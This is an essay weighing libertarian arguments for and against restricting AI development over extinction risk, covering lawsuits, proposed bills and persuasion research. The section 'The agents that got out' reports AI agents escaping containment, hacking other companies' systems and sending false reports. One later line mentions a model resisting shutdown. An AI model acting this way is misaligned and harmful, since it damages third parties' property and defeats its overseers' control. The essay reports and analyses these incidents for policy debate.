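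The four assumptions may not all be necessary. An AI that was very good at hacking and biology could be extremely dangerous even if it remained bad at manual work such as plumbing. The assumption about self-improvement has also become easier to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. AI is already speeding up AI research, though a doubling is far from an explosion.

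### The agents that got out

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs say that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environments, got onto the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed days later. The complaint cites press reports that in other cases in 2026, AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

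Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in AI development in a letter citing incidents in which Anthropic's and Meta's models attacked real computers. *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026), a Cato commentary published that August, disagrees, arguing that the testers were at fault because they had accidentally given the models internet access during an exercise that assumed there was none. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Londoño thinks it unfair to blame a product for its testers' mistakes.

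His explanation is plausible but less reassuring than he suggests, because people will also run the tests on more powerful models and will presumably keep making mistakes. An operator who leaves a valve open at a nuclear power station can harm the neighbours even if the reactor itself is sound.

Londoño accepts that the OpenAI case, in which the agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, was more serious. He compares the model to a monkey's paw, the horror-story charm that grants wishes in ways the owner never wanted. The model followed its evaluators' instructions by methods they had not foreseen, and it exploited weaknesses they had thought it could not reach. He wants companies to learn from this and build better test environments. But one of the main fears about AI is that a system will do what it was told in a disastrous way.

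The incidents are good evidence that AI agents will attack other people's property without being asked, that containment can fail, and that a developer may take days to notice. They are much weaker evidence about extinction. To kill everyone, an AI would also have to survive attempts to shut it down, keep itself running without its developer's help and find a way to kill on an enormous scale, and the reports don't show an agent doing any of these. The reports should raise a reasonable person's estimate of the risk of extinction somewhat, mainly by weakening the assumption that people will stay in control, but the later steps remain about as uncertain as before.

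They also bear on Broughel's 2023 advice to wait for AI's dangers to emerge and deal with them then. He admitted that this might not work for existential risks, "although presumably there will be early signs of problems". Such signs have now appeared. Broughel could still argue that they point to moderate dangers, which existing laws against hacking can handle. But anyone who recommends waiting for warnings should be able to say which warnings would justify acting.

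### A harm too remote to justify force

A person can think an AI catastrophe quite likely and still object to using force against a developer now. In November 2026 Del Schlangen complained in Reason that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, seems to outlaw AI systems because of what they "could do", whether or not they have hurt anyone. The bill covers any system with a listed trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Someone might therefore break the law by possessing a model that has hurt nobody but might help somebody build another model that might hurt people. This objection concerns when force is permissible, so no estimate of the danger answers it. Rothbard's test, which requires an overt and immediate threat, would rule out such a law.

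Read literally, though, Schlangen's complaint would also apply to drunk driving, which the law punishes before anyone gets hurt. Schlangen could reply that a drunk driver may kill someone within minutes and without making any further decision. That is a real difference, but it combines two kinds of remoteness, distance in time and dependence on what people choose to do later.

Distance in time doesn't matter much by itself. A man who buries a bomb with a ten-year timer under a school has wronged the future pupils on the day he buries it, and the police may dig it up immediately. It matters more whether the harm depends on later choices. A developer whose model speeds up research can still decide not to build the next one, and a libertarian can reasonably say that no one should use force against the developer until it builds that next model.

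This works only if people will still have time to act by then, so Epstein's worry about waiting until it is too late applies here too. OpenAI's delay in discovering its escaped agents strengthens that worry a little, though the agents were caught.

The Wilsonville court faced a similar problem. It quoted a standard legal textbook, under which a judge may stop an activity if it is "highly probable" that it will lead to a nuisance. If the harm is merely "uncertain or contingent", the neighbours may have to wait and sue afterwards. Justice Ryan added that the more severe the harm, the less probable it should need to be. A 10% chance of extinction fails the textbook's test but might well pass Ryan's, since nobody would be able to sue afterwards.

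### Forgone benefits

Libertarians often accuse people who would restrict AI of relying on the precautionary principle, which in its simplest form means "better safe than sorry". Broughel agrees with critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that the principle is incoherent because it leaves out the risks of precaution itself. His example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates regulators delayed it by as much as ten years, and he says the delay led to countless deaths in poor countries.

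Londoño finds a similar case in Sanders's letter. Sanders was alarmed that Stanford researchers had used AI to help make new viruses. But these viruses attack bacteria, including bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus of the same kind, so they might one day cure infections that drugs can't. Londoño argues that a pause would stop such discoveries and would hurt farming and new businesses too.

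A consequentialist will count a death that AI would have prevented the same as one it causes. Rights theorists usually don't, since failing to cure a man is different from poisoning him. But they can object to the treatment of golden rice on other grounds, because regulators used force to keep willing farmers from growing it. That objection weakens when a product endangers third parties.

The forgone benefits matter less when the risk is larger. Suppose a ten-year pause would completely remove a 10% risk of extinction. The pause would save 800 million expected lives, or 80 million for each year it lasted. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the pause would be worthwhile even if AI could otherwise have prevented every death. Suppose instead that the risk is 0.38% and the pause would remove only half of it. The pause would then save about 1.5 million expected lives a year,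 and AI would need to prevent only one death in forty for the pause to be a mistake.

A pause might also increase the risk. Broughel suggests that it could hold back well-intentioned companies while rogue states and terrorists carried on. Londoño makes the same point about computer security, where he wants defenders to have better models than attackers. If they are right, a pause would cause deaths both through the delay and through the added danger.

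Still, Broughel thinks the strictest oversight can make sense when a danger is "fairly likely" as well as devastating and irreversible, and he would accept legal limits on access to software that was likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. Someone who believed Hubinger's estimate could ask for restrictions on AI under Broughel's own rule, if one chance in ten counts as fairly likely.

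### Who has to prove what

Broughel puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to regulate. They should show that a problem exists, say what result they want, list the alternatives and rank them, in that order. He requires the problem to be severe or systemic, so a few striking examples are not enough. To establish an existential risk, they would have to show that widespread, irreversible harm could happen and that it is relatively likely under certain conditions.

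He also argues that society should normally rely on markets and growing wealth to cope with dangers as they arise (resilience) rather than use regulation to prevent them (prevention). He supports this with eight scenarios for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. He finds resilience better in four of them, where such AI is impossible or harmless, or where no policy could achieve the desired outcome. In the other four, where the danger is real and policy could work, he says either approach might be better. The scenarios therefore give little support to a presumption for resilience in the cases that people actually argue about.

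Broughel has a better argument in the presumption of liberty, which most libertarians accept. Under this presumption, someone who wants to stop his neighbour from doing something should have to give a reason, and the neighbour shouldn't have to prove that it is safe. Häggström would put the burden of proof on AI developers instead. His side can reply that a developer who endangers strangers is already doing something to them, so the presumption should protect the strangers too.

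Neither side can reasonably demand complete proof. The only conclusive evidence that AI can kill everyone would arrive too late to use, and no developer could rule out every disaster a critic might imagine. A fair compromise would be to require critics to produce credible evidence of a serious danger, and then require the developer to answer it. The developer has the models and the test records, so it can answer much more easily than outsiders can investigate.

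The critics could cite statements by developers and their staff as evidence. Suppose a company's chief executive says there is a 10% chance that its product will kill everyone, and its lawyers then call the risk speculative. The lawyers could mean that the figure is only a guess, that nobody has shown how the disaster would happen, or that it is too remote to justify force, but they can't mean that the probability is tiny. Calling the figure a guess is a poor excuse for the executive personally, just as a man who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a gun is loaded can't defend pulling the trigger by saying that his estimate was unscientific.

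The man's belief makes him reckless, but it doesn't affect whether the gun is loaded. Someone who sincerely thinks his sneezing causes earthquakes doesn't endanger his neighbours. How much weight a developer's estimate deserves depends on how well placed the developer is to know. Hubinger's job is to study whether Anthropic's models will do what people intend, so his opinion deserves some weight, though he spoke for himself and other experts disagree. Petti finds it odd that the most dramatic warnings come from inside the AI companies, and says some industry leaders are pushing for rules that would keep the technology in the hands of a monopoly. That suspicion is reasonable when an executive asks for regulation, but it applies less to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that its product could destroy humanity.

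A developer can also accept the 10% figure and argue that the danger would be greater if it stopped and left AI development to less careful rivals. A company that makes this argument is no longer claiming that the risk is speculative.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

A court may soon have to decide some of these questions. On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

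They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite its name, it isn't limited to disputes between competitors, and it lets a court restrain a business that only "proposes to engage" in such a practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

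- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities in general
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- using models that break into other people's computers
- using models that their developers may be unable to control

The plaintiffs also say that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in law means harm to the health or comfort of a whole community. They cite both past incidents and possible future harm, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Citing both is sensible because the hacking has already happened, so nobody can dismiss it as speculative. Public Citizen's announcement of the suit, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), likewise mentions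 bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline, not extinction.

But evidence of hacking best supports an order to contain the agents better or to stop deploying those that break into computers. To justify a freeze on all new models, the plaintiffs will probably have to rely on the larger future harm. If the judge applies a test like the one in the Illinois textbook, the plaintiffs will need to show that this harm is highly probable, and even Hubinger's estimate falls well short of that. They would have a better chance under a rule like Justice Ryan's, but an Illinois judge's separate opinion does not bind California courts.

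The plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property of their own. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a medical association in 2023, so the argument may succeed. Libertarians are likely to find it weak. They tend to prefer courts to new government agencies, and nuisance law has long protected people's use of their property, but they would expect the plaintiff to be someone whose property the defendant had invaded. Hugging Face would fit that description much better than an advocacy group that diverted resources.

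The complaint quotes the companies' leaders at length and adds that they "are not wrong". To call the danger speculative, the companies may therefore have to contradict their chief executives. The plaintiffs also object that no other industry is allowed to treat its unsafe products as inevitable, in response to the excuse that somebody else would build the same systems anyway.

As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the suit and none of the companies had filed a response. A similar request had been pending since September, when Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. After that filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight states sued OpenAI, asking among other things for an order against self-improving models unless the company could ensure they were aligned with human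 values. Bot Mutiny also notes a suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

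## The reply that the state's remedy is the greater aggression

Even if AI developers violate other people's rights, a libertarian could oppose a law against them, because the victim of a wrong may not do just anything to stop it. If a man puts poison in his neighbour's well, she may stop him, but she may not make the rest of the village pay for a guard or ban them from owning rat poison.

If developers are aggressors, using force against them isn't aggression. The libertarian objection is about the other people a ban would affect. Taxpayers would have to pay for inspectors, a chip dealer would lose honest customers, and a student could go to prison for keeping a forbidden model on her computer, even if she never ran it.

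A consequentialist can weigh these costs against the danger. Suppose enforcement costs $10 billion and removes a 1% risk of killing eight billion people. Taxpayers would then pay $125 for each of the 80 million expected deaths prevented. A strict believer in rights won't accept this argument, because the state is still forcing people who endangered nobody to pay.

### Capture, emergencies and rivals

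Libertarians also expect regulatory capture, in which regulators end up protecting the companies they are supposed to control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. If a law made every developer spend $50 million a year on outside evaluators, a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a startup with $40 million would close, even if everyone who wrote the law meant well. This worry applies more to licences than to bans, since incumbents gain little from a law that stops them too.

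Another objection is that emergency powers outlast emergencies. The United States began withholding income tax from most wages in 1943 to pay for the Second World War, and the practice continues today. An official who can restrict AI until it is safe would lose that power by declaring it safe, and so would have a reason not to.

Governments have already used wide powers over AI with few rules. In June 2026, as Masnick reported on the technology blog Techdirt, Anthropic shut off two newly released models after the Trump administration put export controls on them. Someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, and Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had told the government. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best"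 and at worst unconstitutional. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner 2026) described the system the administration had by October as licensing in all but name. The administration had not published the framework for it, and it was unclear which models the framework covered. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño 2026) argued that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers free expression.

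Finally, foreign rivals weaken the case for a domestic ban, though a ban could still reduce the risk even if they continue. On Block's reasoning about the camp guard, a rival's misconduct doesn't excuse a developer's own, but it does affect whether coercing people at home would protect anyone. Suppose the total risk is about 10%, with domestic companies contributing eight percentage points and foreign ones two. A domestic ban would reduce the risk unless it made the foreign companies at least five times as dangerous. They might hurry to take over the market, but they might also slow down if they had been copying the leaders.

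### Huemer's case for tyranny

Huemer, the libertarian who thinks threats to human survival might justify an intrusive state, begins with the value of the future. If humanity lasts another million years at its present size, and people live for 80 years on average, about 100 trillion people are still to be born. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

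Huemer then argues that technology tends to become more powerful, cheaper to use and no harder to misuse. A jet carries people across an ocean, but the energy that moves it can also destroy a building. If these trends continue, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply. Humanity would then die out almost at once, because among eight billion people somebody would want to do it. Huemer doesn't need to assume that people are wicked, because even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of using such a device in a given year, the chance that nobody would use it that year would be about 1 in 3,000.

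Huemer considers three remedies. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but he doubts they could foresee them all. People could build defences, but he thinks destruction is usually cheaper than defence. When the Soviet Union considered missile defences, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara said the United States would build more missiles. The third remedy is to watch everyone all the time, including officials, and intervene when anybody starts trying to destroy the world. Huemer leaves a fourth item on his list blank for readers to fill in.

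Huemer's premise about human variety is hard to dispute, but his premise about defence is weaker. A reader pointed out that Huemer's own book on anarchism relies on defence taking fewer resources than attack. The reader also doubted that a technology would go from harmless to deadly overnight, and expected smaller disasters to give some warning.

Another reader objected that nothing has destroyed whole peoples more effectively than states. Huemer agreed that states create existential risk, but thought that humanity would last far longer if only large governments had the fatal technology. He reasoned that almost everyone wants to live, so a large group is unlikely to choose extinction. This is a good argument about malice, but the main fear about AI developers is that they will make a mistake. The argument is weak there because the members of a cabinet can all want to live and still believe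 the same faulty safety report.

The harm done by the remedy matters too. If permanent surveillance removed all risk of extinction but made every future life half as good, Huemer's own way of counting would justify it only for a risk above 50%. Huemer's argument meets that condition because he thinks extinction would be nearly certain once anyone could cause it, but Hubinger's figure of 10% does not.

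Restricting AI doesn't currently require anything like Huemer's surveillance, because only a few companies can afford the huge data centres needed to train the most powerful models. A government can watch those companies without watching people in their homes. But suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today and the cost halves every year. It would cost about $1 million in ten years and $1,000 in twenty. A libertarian who accepts a narrow restriction now should therefore ask what measures its supporters will want once a student can afford to train such a model.

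### Do rights give way to catastrophe?

Huemer's argument depends on adding up lives, which believers in side-constraints refuse to do. In an example from Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights*, a sheriff can execute one innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people. Many people who agree with Nozick that the sheriff may not do this would hesitate if the riot would kill eight billion.

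Nozick himself leaves open, in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, whether people may violate side-constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Boaheng and Cooper, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, explore a reading on which the note permits such violations, and connect it with his later departures from the book's libertarianism. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) finds a related gap in Nozick's main text, an "illicit slide" between "to some extent" and "entirely". Showing that rights limit what people may do for the greater good doesn't show that those limits hold however high the stakes.

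Volokh tried to hold to the stricter view in *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (2011). He thinks a government may violate rights if doing so protects rights to a greater extent, so it may tax people to pay for police. But an asteroid, like lightning, doesn't violate anyone's rights. He concluded that taxing people to deflect one might well be immoral, although the US Constitution allows it. He made an exception if news of the asteroid would cause widespread looting, because the tax would then prevent violations of rights. The exception wouldn't apply if the public didn't know about the asteroid.

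Bryan Caplan had suggested the case to Volokh to show that Volokh's theory led to absurdity, and Volokh admitted that his own answer made him uncomfortable. Mises Daily's *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse* defends Volokh against an economist who called the answer insane, but takes the even stricter position that the state may not tax people even to pay for police. Its example for critics is Martians who will blow up the Earth unless humans torture 1,000 infants to death. The article argues that anyone who would hesitate must agree that survival doesn't justify everything.

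That is true, but a tax violates rights much less than torture does. Someone can refuse the Martians and still take $10 from each taxpayer to stop the asteroid. If rights can be overridden only gradually as the stakes rise, a minor right should be overridden long before a child's right not to be tortured. According to Mises Daily, David Friedman instead accepts that such a tax would violate rights and hopes that people would collect it anyway.

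An exception for catastrophes is also easy to abuse, since a government can describe almost any war as a matter of survival. Whoever invokes it should at least have to show that the catastrophe is likely and that the violation would help to prevent it. Likelihood is easy to show for an asteroid on a known course but harder to show for AI, so the disagreement about probability matters here too.

### An asteroid with an owner

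AI differs from Volokh's asteroid because somebody creates the danger. A closer analogy is a mining company that steers an asteroid towards the Earth to mine it for metals, with a 1% chance of hitting the planet. If the asteroid hits, the company will have killed everyone. Volokh's rule would allow a tax to pay for stopping the company, since this would protect people's rights. The tax might not need to be large, because ordering a company to leave an asteroid alone costs much less than deflecting one.

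Libertarians who class accidents separately from threats, as George Smith does, could reply that the company isn't violating anyone's rights by taking the risk. Rothbard would hold the company strictly liable for a collision, but he would still want the danger to be immediate before anyone used force. So the existence of an owner removes Volokh's objection but doesn't prove that the state may act early. It does mean that libertarians don't need an exception for catastrophes, because if the risk is a rights violation, restraining whoever causes it is ordinary self-defence.

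The tax is still a problem for the strictest libertarians. Mises Daily proposes to pay for asteroid defence with pledges instead. People would each promise $100 to whichever company averted the danger, and a panel of astronomers and physicists would judge success by a 95% vote. If 100 million people signed up, the prize would be $10 billion. Neighbours could shame anyone who could afford to contribute but refused.

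A prize of this kind wouldn't work well for AI, because if no catastrophe happened, experts might never agree on who had prevented it. But donors could pay in advance for lawyers and private investigators, who cost much less than rockets. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 are a rough model, though they want an order from a state court.

### Remedies for different wrongs

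The remedy a libertarian can accept depends on what kind of wrong the risk is.

| If the risk is | The natural remedy is | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | An injunction against the aggressor | The aggressor, for any injury |
| A boundary crossing | Prohibition, or permission in return for compensation | The public compensates people whom a prohibition disadvantages; a developer with permission compensates its victims |
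| An externality | A tax, fee or damages equal to the external cost | The developer |

An injunction is the narrowest remedy, since it binds only a developer whom a court has heard. It is also slow, because if a court stops five companies and a sixth starts up, somebody must bring another case. A prohibition covers the sixth company from the beginning, but it may also stop a company with a safe method that the legislators hadn't thought of. A price lets that company proceed, provided somebody can measure how safe it is. Mill's followers can use any of these remedies, because the harm principle determines when society may interfere but doesn't specify the means.

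### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest proposal before the US Congress is an act that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so, and any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules for reviewing models. The agency would also monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

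The first definition is so broad that the act might have applied to a product that was already available. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.

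If the risk is aggression, most of the act goes too far. Reason reports that the act would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six listed traits, and would impose criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations. Someone who funds a company has not threatened anybody, and Reason objects to punishing people for what a system could do. Rothbardians would also reject the new tax-funded department. They could most easily defend the ban on AI that could disempower humanity. It resembles the ban on private hydrogen bombs that the Blocks accept, and the sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

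A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also justifies the act as a way to hold companies to their word. Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if they could no longer operate their technology safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Libertarians take contracts seriously, but the companies received nothing in exchange for these statements, and Rothbard thought that a bare promise shouldn't be legally enforceable.

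The act is easier to justify if the risk is a boundary crossing, because Nozick allows people to prohibit a sufficiently dangerous activity before it injures anyone. He would still want compensation for those whom the prohibition disadvantaged, and the sponsors' summary includes no provision for it. He would also ask whether everything the pause covers is dangerous enough to prohibit. A system that greatly speeds up AI research might be, but a much weaker model with one of the listed traits might not.

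An economist would object that a permanent ban gives developers no reward for making superintelligence safer. A company whose project had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction would face the same prison sentence as one whose project had a 10% chance. The ban makes economic sense if nobody can reliably tell the two projects apart, or if every developer's risk is so large that none could pay for it. The temporary pause is easier to defend because it would end in a review system under which safer models could go ahead.

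Casar has since suggested what he called a "skinny bill", aimed only at recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI). It would probably affect fewer bystanders, but Reason notes that the original act uses the term once without defining it. A narrower bill would still need to set a limit on how much an AI may help its programmers.

### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

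Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains how these would work. Companies would assess the models they use internally as well as those they sell. Evaluators would work on site, as bank examiners do. A qualified agency could block a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards, even during training. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, and would leave companies liable for the damage they cause. Parekh calls the result close to "a license to train", since the government could stop a training run even if no danger was imminent.

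That power fails Rothbard's test for the same reason. Compulsory evaluators fail it too, because they would enter the premises of companies that nobody had shown to be aggressors. But Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators by choice, and libertarians have no grounds to object to evaluators whom a company invites in.

Amodei's plan fits Nozick's theory better than the Sanders act does. The plan restricts a company for lacking safeguards, so the company can regain its freedom by adding them. A temporary block would also disadvantage a company less than a permanent ban would, so the public would owe it less compensation. The requirement to submit to evaluators resembles a right that Mack finds in Nozick, the right to inspect a rival's procedures.

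The plan is an incomplete response to an externality. It gives developers a reason to invest in safety, as a good tax would, but it compensates nobody for the risk that remains. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build its successors, while Anthropic will wait 14 days for now. This speed limit is an odd substitute for a tax because, like a flat fee, it is the same for a fairly safe model as for a very dangerous one.

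The proposed delay is also small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might take the company to a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Older models could continue the research during each wait, so the actual delay would be shorter. Anthropic has separately postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

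### Doing without the state, or limiting it

Soares would prefer a voluntary trading system to a shutdown enforced by states. Under that system, no one would be willing to sell chips, electricity or insurance to a developer that refused to cover its risks. Even Rothbard could not object, since he defended boycotts. But a single large chip supplier could defeat the boycott, and would make a fortune by doing so.

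Soares says he spent years on technical research because he didn't expect governments to solve the problem. The research made too little progress, so he turned to governments as a last resort. He thinks an alliance of states has a better record than any voluntary scheme, and cites nuclear weapons as an example. A libertarian can accept that history and still object that those states built the weapons.

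The companies might also restrain themselves. Parekh reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI capabilities on the day Amodei's essay was published, with no role for government and no means of enforcement. Such an agreement would use no force, but each company would profit by breaking it. The law could also prevent such an agreement, since four companies already face a lawsuit alleging that they illegally agreed to slow down.

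Ball thinks libertarians cannot keep the state out. He writes in Hyperdimensional that national security officials will certainly notice a technology that people can use as a weapon, and will then try to control it completely. He most fears a government monopoly on advanced AI, which would give the state unprecedented power over its citizens and deprive them of AI's benefits. He thinks denying the dangers only delays the state's intervention. He would rather write narrow rules now, with private institutions between the state and the laboratories, so that officials have some control but not too much.

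This argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely. Ball worries about disasters such as a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, far more than the $800 billion he says Anthropic is worth. The argument also answers part of the objection about emergency powers. The export controls of June 2026 and the unpublished licensing framework both came without a new AI law from Congress, so defeating every bill would still leave developers subject to officials with few written limits.

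Ball could still be wrong about what happens next. One of his readers worried that government review of models before release could become full control under a later administration, and hoped for a light check instead. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026), Londoño gives a reason to expect light rules. Any bill must survive the veto of a president whose administration says it wants light rules. The veto restrains Congress only while the president holds that view, and the same administration imposed the export controls.

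Narrow rules might also help if Ball has underestimated the danger. An inspector who checks whether a model can help with cyberattacks might notice that it also resists being shut down. If the inspector then concluded that nobody could safely build the next model, Ball would have to reject that warning or give up his opposition to bans.

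## Evidence on whether these arguments persuade libertarians

Libertarians might have good reasons to accept the argument and still reject it. No published experiment appears to have tested the harm, aggression or externality version on libertarians as a separate group. The nearest evidence comes from research on libertarians' values, experiments on other political issues and tests of messages about AI.

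### What libertarians value

Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, analysed questionnaires that 157,804 Americans filled in on a research website. They included 11,994 self-described libertarians, four fifths of whom were men. Because all the participants were volunteers, the results can't show what share of libertarians holds any particular view, but they allow comparisons with the liberals and conservatives who used the same site. A smaller group, including 525 libertarians, answered questions about liberty.

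| Average score, from 0 to 5 | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2.73 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| Fairness | 3.09 | 3.76 | 3.02 |
| Economic liberty | 4.27 | 2.32 | 3.88 |
| Lifestyle liberty | 4.47 | 3.89 | 3.51 |

On harm, libertarians scored 1.15 standard deviations below liberals. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average libertarian gives harm less weight than about seven in eight liberals do. The gap with conservatives was much smaller, at 0.34 standard deviations. The share of men in each group explains little of the gap with liberals, since libertarian men scored 1.07 standard deviations below liberal men.

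The questionnaire measures something closer to compassion than to Mill's principle, so these scores may be less discouraging than they seem for anyone who wants to persuade libertarians that AI developers are harming people. One question is how much people consider someone's emotional suffering when judging whether an act is right or wrong. A libertarian can care little about that and still firmly believe that nobody may risk other people's lives.

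The liberty scores are more encouraging. Libertarians scored highest on the three statements about lifestyle liberty, one of which is that people may live as they please as long as they leave everyone else just as free. Soares relies on the same limit when he cites the adage about the fist and the nose. Some libertarians, though, may have been agreeing mainly with the part about living as they please.

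Iyer and colleagues also found that libertarians gave somewhat more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than liberals or conservatives did, so many libertarians may be more willing than Nozick was to add up lives. The paper cites earlier research in which libertarians were less outraged than other groups by trade in body parts for transplant, so Soares's idea of putting a price on the risk of death may offend them less than it offends most people. However, libertarians also scored highest on reactance, the tendency to resist when someone tries to restrict one's choices, and an argument for a ban could easily provoke it.

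### Arguing from the audience's own values

Soares is using what psychologists call moral reframing, arguing for a policy from the audience's values instead of one's own. Few people do this unprompted. When researchers asked 93 American liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals, such as loyalty. Conservatives did no better when they wrote for liberals.

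The same researchers then tested whether reframing works. In one experiment, 258 people read an article arguing for universal health care, either because health care is a right or because uninsured people spread disease. Conservatives who read about disease supported the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, 0.38 points more on a five-point scale. In another, with 306 people, liberals supported military spending about half a point more after reading that the armed forces help poor people get ahead than after reading that they unite the nation. In a third, with 261 people, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading an article that described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans.

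None of these experiments tested libertarians separately, and their measure of ideology would not have distinguished libertarians from moderates. Participants rated themselves from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative) on social policy and again on economic policy, and the researchers averaged the two. The libertarians studied by Iyer and colleagues rated themselves 2.49 on social issues and 6.10 on economic ones. Those ratings average 4.3, near the midpoint of the scale.

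Later results are mixed. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* describes two studies of messages about the 2016 presidential candidates. The second found some signs of an effect, but the main statistical tests were weak or negative. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* tested reframed arguments for using more AI. An appeal to different moral values changed liberals' support but not conservatives'. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed 2026 replication of a well-known finding that patriotic messages make conservatives more pro-environmental.

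The largest test, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* by Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), tried ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. A message about keeping American land pure was among the stronger ones, according to ScienceUpFirst's short summary of the same title. But the messages worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats, so there is little sign that any succeeded by matching conservative values.

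The closest thing to a test of Soares's approach is *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first asked people why they might not wear a mask. Among conservatives, 35% said it was their choice, compared with 3% of liberals. The researchers then showed 597 other conservatives one of five short videos. A video that appealed to loyalty to America reduced opposition to masks for at least a week, but one that appealed to liberty had no significant effect.

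The liberty video's failure suggests that talk of liberty may not persuade people who value it. But the video argued that masks would protect freedom by preventing lockdowns. This is much closer to Ball's case for AI regulation, in which narrow rules now prevent total state control later, than to Soares's. A video in Soares's style would have argued that going without a mask puts other people at risk without their consent. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that the lockdown argument failed because viewers who doubted that masks worked had no reason to think masks would prevent lockdowns. Libertarians who doubt that AI is dangerous may react the same way to any argument that starts from the danger.

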